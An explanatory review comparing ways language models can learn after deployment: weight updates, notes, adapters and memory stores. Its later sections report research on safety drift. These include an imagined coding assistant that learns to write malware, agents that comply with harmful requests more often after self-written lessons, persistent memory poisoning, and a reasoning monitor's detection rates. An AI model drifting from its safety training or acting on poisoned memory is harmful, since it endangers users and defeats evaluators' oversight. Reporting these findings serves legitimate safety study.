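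Xu and colleagues' example of a large gap depends heavily on what they assume about the frozen model. The task is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant c and take the remainder after dividing by a prime. If the prime is 101 and c is 17, then 6 and 9 give 54 + 17 = 71. A learner that already knows the form of the rule can work out c from this one example and answer every other pair. Xu and colleagues assume that a frozen model would do badly because language models are poor at this kind of arithmetic. But a frozen model that also knew the form of the rule could write "c is 17" in its notes and use a calculator. The theorem's gap is largest when the rule is simple, and simple rules also tend to be the easiest to write in notes.

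The theorem also assumes that training finds the right rule. LittleLearner's results and the reversal curse both show that it may not.

The existing measurements of α conflict. The models that Lepori and colleagues tested could rarely apply a grid they had inferred from context, while newer models have almost mastered the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Xu and colleagues cite two comparisons of learning in weights with learning from context or an external store. In the first, published by Marius Mosbach and colleagues in 2023, fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised about equally well when both used the same model and examples. In the second, which is more recent, an agent did better with its reflections stored in its weights than in an external store.

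None of these settles the question, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the two methods on a leading model with equal computing power. They propose a test in which an agent meets concepts one at a time over many sessions and then has to combine them in new ways. If a frozen model with notes consistently matched a model whose weights change, given the same experience and resources, they would accept that their claim about performance was wrong for that kind of work.

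### The brain's two memory systems

Xu and colleagues also appeal to the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from many of them. The hippocampus replays recent experiences, especially during sleep, and the cortex gradually absorbs what they have in common. This avoids catastrophic forgetting because the cortex changes in small steps and mixes new material with old. An agent that only keeps notes resembles a brain whose hippocampus never passes anything to the cortex.

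They connect this with a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, in which beginners and experts sorted physics problems. Beginners grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by the principle that solved them, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise reorganises knowledge, and that adding examples to a store doesn't do that.

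The analogy is a good reason to take slow learning seriously, but it doesn't show that a frozen model needs it. People have to change their brains to become experts because they have nowhere else to keep what they learn. Even a fresh memory in the hippocampus is a change in the connections between brain cells. Unlike a model, a person can't reread a million tokens of notes before answering a question. A language model also starts with a lot of general knowledge in its weights. It has read about conservation of energy many times, so in physics it is more like an expert who has just changed jobs than a beginner. This advantage is much smaller in a field that is new to everyone.

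Expertise isn't always a matter of abstract principles, either. Xu and colleagues say that a chess grandmaster in a new position reasons from principles rather than looking for the most similar old one. But a classic 1973 study by William Chase and Herbert Simon emphasised the huge number of familiar patterns that strong players recognise. Those patterns sound more like a very good store of examples than a set of principles, although the player doesn't have to search the store deliberately.

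Memory loss gives better evidence for the distinction between records and skills. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a frozen model to someone with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. The most famous such patient, Henry Molaison, lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered doing it before. An agent with notes has the opposite condition, because it keeps a record of its practice but the practice doesn't change its weights. It may still do the job well by reading the record, but only if the record contains what it needs.

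The theory also gives the fast store an essential role, and Xu and colleagues recommend using both kinds of memory. The two might help each other. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* discusses tests of whether a model that can identify its current task from context targets its weight updates better and so forgets less.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit, and it is the most plausible example of what notes would miss. But people leave knowledge unwritten for different reasons, and not all of them are a problem for a model with notes.

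Some knowledge goes unwritten because everyone concerned already has it. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians' proofs are full of tacit assumptions and rely on what other mathematicians understand. Putting a proof into Lean means spelling all of this out. That can take a great deal of work, but this kind of knowledge can be written down.

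Some knowledge goes unwritten because nobody realises that it matters. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none of them succeeded from published descriptions without also having contact with people who had already built one. Some of what they were missing was simple, such as how short a particular wire had to be. An agent that keeps full records of its attempts could discover a detail like this by comparing failures with successes, and then write it down in one sentence.

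Judgements that a person makes reliably but can't explain are hard to put into notes. Patel's editors may know that a clip will appeal to his audience without being able to say why, and the biologist may be unable to explain how they pick out macrophages. But notes can include examples, such as rough and finished versions of the same video, or slides that the biologist has labelled. Examples can convey a style without anyone describing it, as Patel's rewritten paragraph did. However, adding more examples can also make a model worse, as Yen and colleagues found with chess players' records. Physical skills, like playing the saxophone, are even harder to convey in notes.

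A system could also save something other than text while leaving the model frozen. For example, developers can train a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors placed in front of the model's input. The vectors don't have to correspond to words, so they might capture a pattern that no one can describe. Soft prompts are a borderline case because they are stored outside the model but produced by training.

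Even soft prompts have limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested them on small networks that predict coin flips. Suppose a network has learned to treat every possible bias as equally likely, and its new task has only two kinds of coin, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. Seeing more flips can make the network surer of one particular bias, but no series of flips can teach it that the bias must be one of these two. In the experiments with a mixture of two coins, the best soft prompt improved the predictions but couldn't make them optimal, while some methods of changing the weights could.

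A language model has an advantage over these small networks because someone can tell it that there are only two kinds of coin. But a sentence like that may not capture an editor's sense of what an audience will like.

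## Can weight updates after deployment do better?

If notes can't capture everything an editor learns, one alternative is to train the model on its experience. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), the broadest test of this so far, compared rewritten prompts with several kinds of weight update. All but one of its tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. No method did best on everything.

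### Eight methods, one protocol

Two of the eight methods leave the weights alone and edit text: GEPA rewrites a prompt, and ACE adds to a playbook.

Four methods change all the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) trains it to match the output of a "teacher", which in this study was the model as it stood after the previous stage. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question eight times and gives answer i the score

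Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the eight answers and σ is their standard deviation. Training then makes the answers with positive scores more likely. SDPO also starts from several answers per question, but it trains the model to prefer the better ones to the worse ones.

The last two methods compress context. Cartridges trains a small block of keys and values to replace a long text. In-place TTT updates some weights on each input and resets them before the next.

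Each method went through a series of stages, usually with about 500 training examples per stage. After every stage, the model took the tests for all of them. If R(i, j) is its accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, R(0, j) is its accuracy before any training and K is the number of stages, then

backward transfer = Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)] / (K − 1), summed over k = 1 to K − 1,

forward transfer = Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)] / (K − 1), summed over k = 2 to K.

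Backward transfer measures how later training changes earlier abilities, so a negative value means forgetting. Suppose a model trains on three subjects in turn. Its score on the first falls from 60% right after training to 55% at the end, and its score on the second falls from 70% to 50%. Its backward transfer is the average change on those two subjects, (−5 − 20)/2 = −12.5 points. Forward transfer measures whether training on earlier subjects helps with later ones before the model has trained on those. Patel's editors have a lot of forward transfer, because each video they cut prepares them for the next.

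### Three subjects in a row

In the first test, the model learned to choose software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. GEPA's large gain in finance disappeared once training moved on to biology, and ACE was only slightly more stable. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above where they had started. SDPO also finished with gains in finance and biology. With Cartridges and In-place TTT, scores mostly stayed flat or fell.

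GEPA kept editing the same prompt, so the biology stage replaced instructions that had worked for finance. A firm could easily prevent this forgetting by saving the finance prompt in its own file and loading it for financial questions, but the test didn't include that option. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may also have come from losing formatting instructions, because each subject required a different answer format and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero.

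### Facts that changed

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In each of three stages, the model learned from 500 changes and then answered questions about 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones.

GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 24% in the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%, a difference of only three questions. The frozen model still had those facts in its weights, so removing the prompt would presumably have restored the score. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 30% to 15%, and deleting text can't reverse a change to the weights. GRPO did best among the methods that changed weights, scoring an average of 1.6 points above the untrained model.

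Many Wikipedia edits only change how something is written, which made this test noisy. A cleaner version left out such edits and gave partial credit for near misses. In that version, most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared, but SDFT still failed to learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 out of 1 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

Reinforcement learning was the best way to revise facts in the weights, but the improvement was small. One likely reason is that it can only reward answers the model already gives sometimes, and a model is unlikely to guess the new version of a fact that has just changed. If an office switches to year-first dates, editing a note the model reads should work much better than updating its weights.

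### Weak signals and long chains

In the third test, the model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after it filed its annual report. The model trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. A single report is a poor predictor of the share price, so the model could improve only by learning weak patterns across many reports.

SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on years it hadn't yet reached but stayed near 50% on past years. GRPO got worse on both. If a share price rises by luck, GRPO still rewards every answer of "up", so it reinforces noise. ACE improved on past years but not on future ones, and GEPA mostly added generic advice about financial analysis to its prompt.

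The 62% is weak evidence of learning. By then, 2020 was the only future year left, so the score comes from just 50 reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time. Share prices also crashed in early 2020, when many companies were filing their reports, so a model that tended to predict "down" could have scored well without learning anything from the reports.

In the agent test, which was the closest to ordinary work, an agent had to complete a chain of steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. A single mistake failed the whole chain. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0%, but the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

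Playbooks and weight updates can therefore both help agents, but this test can't show which helps more, because it used different models for the two. The smaller model was also trained on successful attempts by larger models, so its gain isn't evidence that an agent can improve by training on its own experience. The playbook had no separate test chains, so part of its gain may have come from tasks the agent had already practised.

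Results from small models may also understate what notes can do, because leading models are better at writing and following instructions and can reason before they answer. Leading models may also respond differently to training.

### Moving context into the weights

The original version of SDFT has a different teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. Suppose a firm has a good example of an invoice with day-first dates. The teacher receives a new request together with the example. The student receives only the request and writes an answer. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher. In its basic form, the quantity to minimise is

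L(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log[π_θ(y|x) / π(y|x, c)],

where x is the request, c is the example, y is a possible answer, π_θ is the student's probability and π is the teacher's. It reaches zero when the student does without the example what the teacher does with it. The lesson then stays in the weights after the example is gone.

Because the student is trained on its own answers, training corrects mistakes it makes. The teacher's output is also in the model's own style, so matching it requires a smaller change than imitating an answer someone else wrote, and smaller changes tend to cause less forgetting.

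Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The table shows how often the model got every detail right and how well it did on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
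| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model given the right article | 91% | 100% |

SDFT performed almost as well as a frozen model with perfect retrieval. Real retrieval sometimes misses relevant text, so SDFT might do better than ordinary retrieval on questions like these. In another experiment, one model learned science, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept each skill while learning the next.

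SDFT depends on how well the model learns in context. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. If the model misinterprets the example, the teacher passes the error on. Models that use context better should therefore also get better weight updates. SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It can also teach the model odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text.

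O'Neill and colleagues got worse results from distillation. After training on all 20 invented facts, their model correctly answered 27% to 31% of questions about the earlier ones when distillation used its own answers and 13% when it used the teacher's. Ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples had reached 46%.

The kind of fact may explain part of the difference. Most of O'Neill and colleagues' facts contradicted what the model already knew, such as a metal that melts when cooled, whereas the disasters of 2025 were simply new. A teacher built from the old model may keep to what that model knew when a new fact contradicts it, which would also fit SDFT's failure on changed Wikipedia facts. But their model was also smaller, and it learned the facts separately. *iSDFT* (2026) points to a different weakness in SDFT, which favours learning new material over keeping old material because it treats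 the teacher as the complete answer.

### Protecting what is already there

Another approach is to restrict which weights can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed sparse memory fine-tuning in 2025 for models with special memory layers. These layers contain a very large number of slots, but each token uses only a few. The method finds the slots that a new text uses unusually often and permanently updates only those, by training on next-token prediction. When the model learned new facts this way, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning.

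Reducing the overlap between weight updates doesn't always reduce forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues trained each fact's add-on weights to overlap less with those for earlier facts. The overlap fell by more than half, but the model remembered the earlier facts hardly any better.

Rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training material, can work well. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on six tasks in sequence. After the sixth, the model retained 84.8% of its recall of the first task if half of the material in each later update was old, and 19.3% if none was. But rehearsal requires stored examples, so a system that learns this way still needs a memory outside its weights.

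Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a model to choose where to store each new text. The model reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers. The system then trains small add-on weights for those layers on statements that follow from the passage, and merges them into the model permanently. To teach the model to choose well, Wang and colleagues used the reward

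r = u − λf,

where u measures how well it learned the new passage, f measures how much it forgot of earlier ones, and λ sets the balance between them.

After updating on 100 passages, the model correctly answered 20.5% of questions about the earlier ones, compared with 1.3% for a similar method that didn't choose which layers to update. Always updating the last ten layers did nearly as well, at 20.1%. But the original model had scored 28.2% without seeing any passages, so the updates lowered its accuracy on these questions.

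The method looked better on long documents, which the model learned in segments. For the shorter of these documents, the updated model answered 42.3% of questions correctly without access to the text, while the original model answered 38.0% correctly with the full document in its context. That test included only 40 documents.

### Learning while reading

Test-time training usually has a more modest aim, which is to help a model with the text in front of it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model, TTT-E2E, that trains on a document as it reads. It tries to predict each token, and after every 1,000 or so it updates some of its weights:

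Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁).

Here ℓᵢ is the average prediction error on batch i, and η is the step size. A document of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so anything the model keeps from earlier has to be in the weights.

The updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the model. Each updated layer sits beside a similar layer that never changes, which protects earlier knowledge. During the original training, Tandon and colleagues simulated the updates on each document and adjusted the starting weights to give low errors after the updates. In a small demonstration, training on the context helped very little without this preparation.

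A TTT-E2E model with 3 billion weights predicted long texts slightly better than a model with full attention, and processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. But it was very bad at exact recall. It found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, an article about the same work, compares the updated weights to a brain and retrieval to a notepad for details such as a shopping list. An assistant built this way might learn how a firm writes its letters but forget an invoice number. It would also lose what it had learned when it moved on to a new document, because the weights then return to their starting values.

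Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, keep full attention and change only the weights that produce queries. Their aim is to fix a problem they call score dilution. Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens, so a relevant passage can lose out to many slightly less relevant ones. If m other tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, its share is at most

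1 / (1 + me^−Δ).

With 1,000 such tokens and a gap of 2, this is about 0.7%. Writing out more reasoning doesn't help much, because the model still has to use the same weights to find the passage.

The method first reads the whole context and stores its keys and values. It then takes 32 training steps, each on a random stretch of 128 tokens, which adjust the queries so that the model predicts the text better. This takes about as much computation as generating 8,192 tokens of reasoning. It raised Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 12.6 points on parts of one long-context benchmark and 14.1 points on parts of another. The gains were largest on tasks that required finding scattered evidence and small on summarization. Each update is specific to one input, so it doesn't carry over to the next task.

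### Layers that learn at different speeds

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced Titans at the end of 2024. It adds a small memory network, M, whose weights change as the model reads. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and training reduces the error

‖M(k) − v‖².

An unexpected token produces a larger error and so changes the memory more. The model also learns how quickly old material should fade. The largest version in the paper had only 760 million weights.

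Their later work on Nested Learning treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In a standard language model, attention adapts to every token and the weights never change, with nothing in between. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* compares enlarging such a model's context window to giving someone with amnesia a bigger notepad.

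Hope, the model that came out of this work, has layers that update at different rates between these extremes. The faster layers respond to recent text and the slower ones retain lasting information, much as the theory of complementary learning systems describes. In one experiment, Behrouz and colleagues added such layers to a Llama 3 model and had it learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its Manchu when it learned Kalamang, but with layers that updated at three different rates, it kept nearly all of it.

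This is learning within one long input, so it doesn't show that the model would still know Manchu a month later. A developer could save the changed layers between sessions, but each user would need their own copy of those layers, and the server could no longer process many users' requests together using one shared set of weights.

### Compressing a library into a cartridge

Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Cartridges in 2025. A cartridge is a short, trained block of keys and values that the server loads in place of a long text. The model writes questions and answers about the text, and training on these adjusts the block until the model responds as it would with the full text in its context. The model's own weights stay frozen. The cartridge is a file that lasts until someone deletes it, which makes it a borderline case, like a soft prompt. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that cartridges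 could match in-context learning with about a fortieth of the memory.

Cartridges had a much harder task in the eight-method comparison. By the last stage of the Wikipedia test, a cartridge with room for 2,048 tokens had to represent nearly 1,500 articles, so it isn't surprising that cartridges added little there. They did better in the share-price test, where accuracy stayed at about 55% to 58% on both past and future years, compared with about 50% before training. The model also had the full report in its context, so the cartridge didn't have to supply the details. For recalling facts, cartridges seem better suited to a fixed body of text that many people ask about, such as a firm's manuals, than to a growing record of experience.

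| Method | What changes | What it learns from | Does the change outlast the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | All or some of the weights | Its own output when it has an example | Yes |
| GRPO | All or some of the weights | Rewards for its answers | Yes |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few memory slots | Next-token prediction | Yes |
| Self-consolidating models | Layers that the model selects | Next-token prediction on material derived from the text | Yes |
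| Cartridges | A separate block of keys and values | Its own output when it has the full text | Yes, as a file |
| TTT-E2E | Some layers in the last quarter of the model | Next-token prediction | No |
| Bansal and colleagues' method | The weights that produce queries | Next-token prediction | No |
| Titans and Hope | Memory layers | Errors in recalling values from keys | Only if someone saves the layers |

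### Using both kinds of memory

Some systems combine weight updates with text. *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a separate model to suggest mistakes that an agent might make on a new problem. The agent uses these suggestions alongside the reflections it writes after failed attempts, as in Reflexion. The table shows results for an agent using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Memory | Programming (HumanEval) | Competition maths (MATH) | Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) |
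|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 48.2% | 57.7% |
| Written reflections | 76.2% | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Written reflections and retrieved solutions | 79.6% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Written reflections and the trained model | 82.9% | 68.0% | 78.3% |

Retrieved solutions helped more in maths, where seeing a similar problem is useful, and the trained model helped more on the other two tests. Using all three gave the best maths score, 75.5%. The trained model's lead in programming depended on training data from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. When Llama wrote the data itself, the trained model scored 78.1%, slightly below the agent with retrieved solutions. Yao and colleagues also did this training before the test, so the agent's experience during the test never changed the weights.

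Context might also make weight updates safer, if Chan is right that it helps a model target them. Suppose an assistant trains on British invoices. If the context shows that the invoices are British, training can teach the model to put the day first for British clients without changing how it writes dates for American ones. Without that context, training may change the date format for everyone.

However, a context that already contains the answer can prevent learning altogether, as Park and colleagues found with their invented news. A useful context identifies the task without giving away the answer. It should also cover only one task, since tasks that share a context can interfere with each other, as Li and colleagues showed.

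### What assistants do in practice

No widely used assistant appears to update its weights from one person's conversations. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) still describes models as frozen once deployed. In their 2026 conference paper, *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues call learning after deployment one of the biggest abilities that current systems lack.

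Abdi and colleagues name hardware memory as one obstacle to updating weights after deployment. A 70-billion-weight model takes 140 gigabytes, which is enough to run it but not to train it. The usual training method also stores gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes. Training only small add-on weights needs much less memory. Evolutionary strategies avoid gradients by trying random changes and favouring those that work, but they can cause catastrophic forgetting, as the paper's title states.

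Developers retrain models, and organisations can further train open-weight models for their own purposes. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of an existing open-weight model, with an emphasis on high-stakes professional work, including law and tax. The model improved across many abilities, including some that the training didn't target, with almost none of the forgetting that narrow training usually causes. This is good evidence that large, carefully planned updates can work, but it doesn't show that a model could safely update itself after every conversation.

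When a company retrains on usage data, it pools conversations from many people, selects what to use and tests the new model before releasing it. This can teach the next model habits that are useful to many users, such as checking which date format a client prefers. Retraining more often would bring these improvements sooner, but the employee who corrected her assistant on Monday would still need a note recording her firm's format, because other firms use the same model.

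## Why keep what is learned outside the weights?

A developer might save a customer's correction as a note even if training the model on it worked better than any note and caused no forgetting. The updated model would take up a server's memory for as long as the customer used it, and it would no longer be the model that passed the safety tests.

### A separate model for each customer

One set of weights normally serves many customers at once. Giving each of 1,000 customers a separate copy of an 8-billion-weight model, at 16 gigabytes per copy, would take 16 terabytes.

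The usual compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where a layer of the original model computes Wx from its input x, the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + BAx,

where A and B are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter has a rank of 16, which means that A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

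Kliukovkin (2026) examined 7,051 public adapters in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* The median adapter file for an 8-billion-weight model was 160 mebibytes (MiB), which shrinks to about 80 MiB in a server's memory. A thousand adapters of this size plus one shared copy of the model would take about 100 gigabytes, compared with 16 terabytes for a thousand full copies of the model.

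The server can merge an adapter into W, which avoids extra computation but again requires a separate copy of the weights for each adapter. If it keeps the adapter separate from W, it has to do extra computation for every token. It also generally can't reuse keys and values computed with one adapter when it runs another. If every employee had their own adapter, the server would have to process the firm's style guide separately for each employee.

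Some adapters are even smaller. In VeRA, all customers share the matrices A and B, and each customer has only two short vectors per layer. Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Scute*, served 64 to 1,024 very small adapters on one graphics processor. The processor handled at least 1.5 times as many requests as it did with the same adapters converted to LoRA.

Notes also take up memory while the model is reading them. Llama 3.1 8B needs 128 kibibytes for each token in its context, so an 80-MiB adapter uses as much memory as 640 tokens of notes. An adapter could therefore take less memory to serve than a long file of notes. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so the developer has to train it again for each new release, while any new model can read the old notes. Large collections of adapters are also less well tested. For the 47 systems where Kliukovkin could find the number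 of adapters used in the main experiment, the median was 20.

### Keeping customers apart

If a developer trains shared weights on one firm's invoices, the model might reveal that firm's prices to a competitor. Separate adapters or separate stores avoid this, but a store that several people share can still leak information between them. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that work for several users, each allowed to see only certain information. Without memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of the checks found information where the wrong user could see it. With both private and shared memory, this rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%. Memory also made the agents' work 14 to 25 percentage points more complete, so a firm would have a reason to accept the risk.

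A store that belongs to one person can leak as well. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five commercial assistants in June and July 2026, using accounts for invented people. In a proof-of-concept test with email, Gemini disclosed stored personal details to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

### Removing one fact

A user can delete a line from a file or restore yesterday's version. A developer can also restore yesterday's weights from a saved copy. What is hard is undoing one update while keeping the later ones. After n updates, the weights are

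wₙ = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ,

where w₀ is the starting point and each Δ is the change from one update. Subtracting Δ₁ doesn't give the weights the model would have had without the first lesson, because training calculated every later change from weights that already included it. To get those weights, the developer has to return to w₀ and repeat all the later updates.

Removing information from a trained model is called machine unlearning. Exact unlearning means retraining without the unwanted data, which is often too expensive to do for every request, according to *The Unseen Threat* (2026). *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy methods, describes a version that splits the data among several smaller models, so the developer retrains only those that used the deleted item. Separate adapters also limit retraining. Deleting a firm's adapter removes everything the firm taught the model, but removing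 one fact still requires retraining the adapter on the rest of the firm's data.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model stops revealing the information, but the information may still be there. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) could still extract it from models' internal representations after unlearning had apparently succeeded. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that later training on harmless data can make a model reveal the information again. Britain's data protection regulator warns in draft guidance, quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that erasing personal data "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting the model.

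Deleting stored text is easier than removing information from a model's weights, but only if the system finds every copy. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) put a message containing an invented secret code in an agent's memory, had the system summarize it, and then deleted the message. A single question recovered the code about two-thirds of the time, because the summary still contained it. Removing or rebuilding every summary based on the message solved the problem. But the test kept a complete record of which summaries came from which messages, and a real assistant may not.

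Even after every copy of a fact is deleted, other information can reveal it. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) deleted a user's preference for diving in warm tropical water, but a model inferred it from the user's remaining pictures, which included a dive watch and a coral reef. Across many such tests, the remaining text revealed 18.3% of deleted facts and the remaining pictures revealed 12.0%. Text-only systems that had deleted an entry revealed it less than 1% of the time when asked directly, compared with 17% for a model that had only been told to forget.

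Commercial assistants vary widely in how reliably they delete personal information. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could from their accounts, ChatGPT still revealed personal details in answer to 26.7% of direct questions, compared with 23.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. The audit used only two invented people, and OpenAI was replacing ChatGPT's memory system at the time, so ChatGPT may do better now. The low figures for Claude and Gemini suggest that developers can make deletion from an external store fairly reliable.

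### What a safety test covers

When the weights are fixed, a safety test applies to the model that people will use until the next release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) argues that this would no longer be true if models learned continually in their weights.

Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, often because they have a legitimate reason for asking. CodeBot learns from these conversations that an objection usually means it should help. After thousands of such conversations, it may help people it would once have refused, although nobody attacked it. This can happen because learning changes the same weights that encode its safety training.

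More frequent testing might not be enough, because a model that learns from the tests could learn to pass them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift before someone must test it again, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that implement safety from the parts that learn. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

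Chan similarly warns that many methods of evaluation and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) assume a single model that doesn't change. Dario Amodei agreed, telling the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that agents with fixed weights meet a huge range of situations, but "it's the same agent" each time, which has made alignment easier. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, and wondered whether the way to make AI safe might be to do without it. He thought an international agreement not to use it was at least conceivable. That same month, however, he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

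### Notes also change behaviour

Amodei's "same agent" has the same weights from day to day, but an agent with memory also has notes written after the model was tested. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that an agent can become less safe whether it learns through its weights or through notes. Every model they tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated for itself. With its weights unchanged, Qwen3-Coder-480B went from refusing 99.4% of requests for harmful code to refusing 54.4% after it was given notes from its own work on software bugs.

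Notes can make an agent less safe even when they contain nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect lessons from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful requests. To check whether the longer prompt caused any effect, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out the harmful requests.

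| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons evidently mattered much more than their length. Zhao and colleagues think this is because lessons from successful work explain how to finish a task, which makes a model more inclined to act than to refuse. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

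*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools. With these updates, the agents completed 47.2% of tasks, up from 35.7%. The updating agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching agents that couldn't update themselves passed all 720. That comparison exaggerates the risk, because the researchers searched for tests that only the updating agent failed. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the failure rates were 32% with updates and 24% without. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when specifically asked to.

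An agent that keeps notes therefore needs testing after it has learned, just as a model with updated weights does. Notes make the testing easier, because an evaluator can clear them to get back the agent that passed the original tests, then restore them a few at a time to find the one that causes a problem.

Notes can also carry malicious text from one session to the next. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack that would have ended with the conversation can last if the agent automatically saves material from an untrusted source. *MemSecBench* (2026) followed malicious entries from when they were saved to their later effects and attempts at repair. Every combination of model and harness it tested was vulnerable. Training on untrusted material carries the same risk, and with shared weights it could affect every customer, not just the people whose agents read a bad note.

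### Does anyone read the notes?

People can only catch a bad note in an agent's memory if they read it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*MemoSync*, 2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. As their memory files grew, 11 of them rarely read the files in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent was following. The researchers then built a tool that shows which notes the agent is using and lets the developer approve changes. In a study with 132 participants, people with this tool did better at programming tasks than people with automatic memory or plain text files, without reporting a heavier workload.

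Software can do some of the checking. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of risk. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, where the problem could be hidden in the code.

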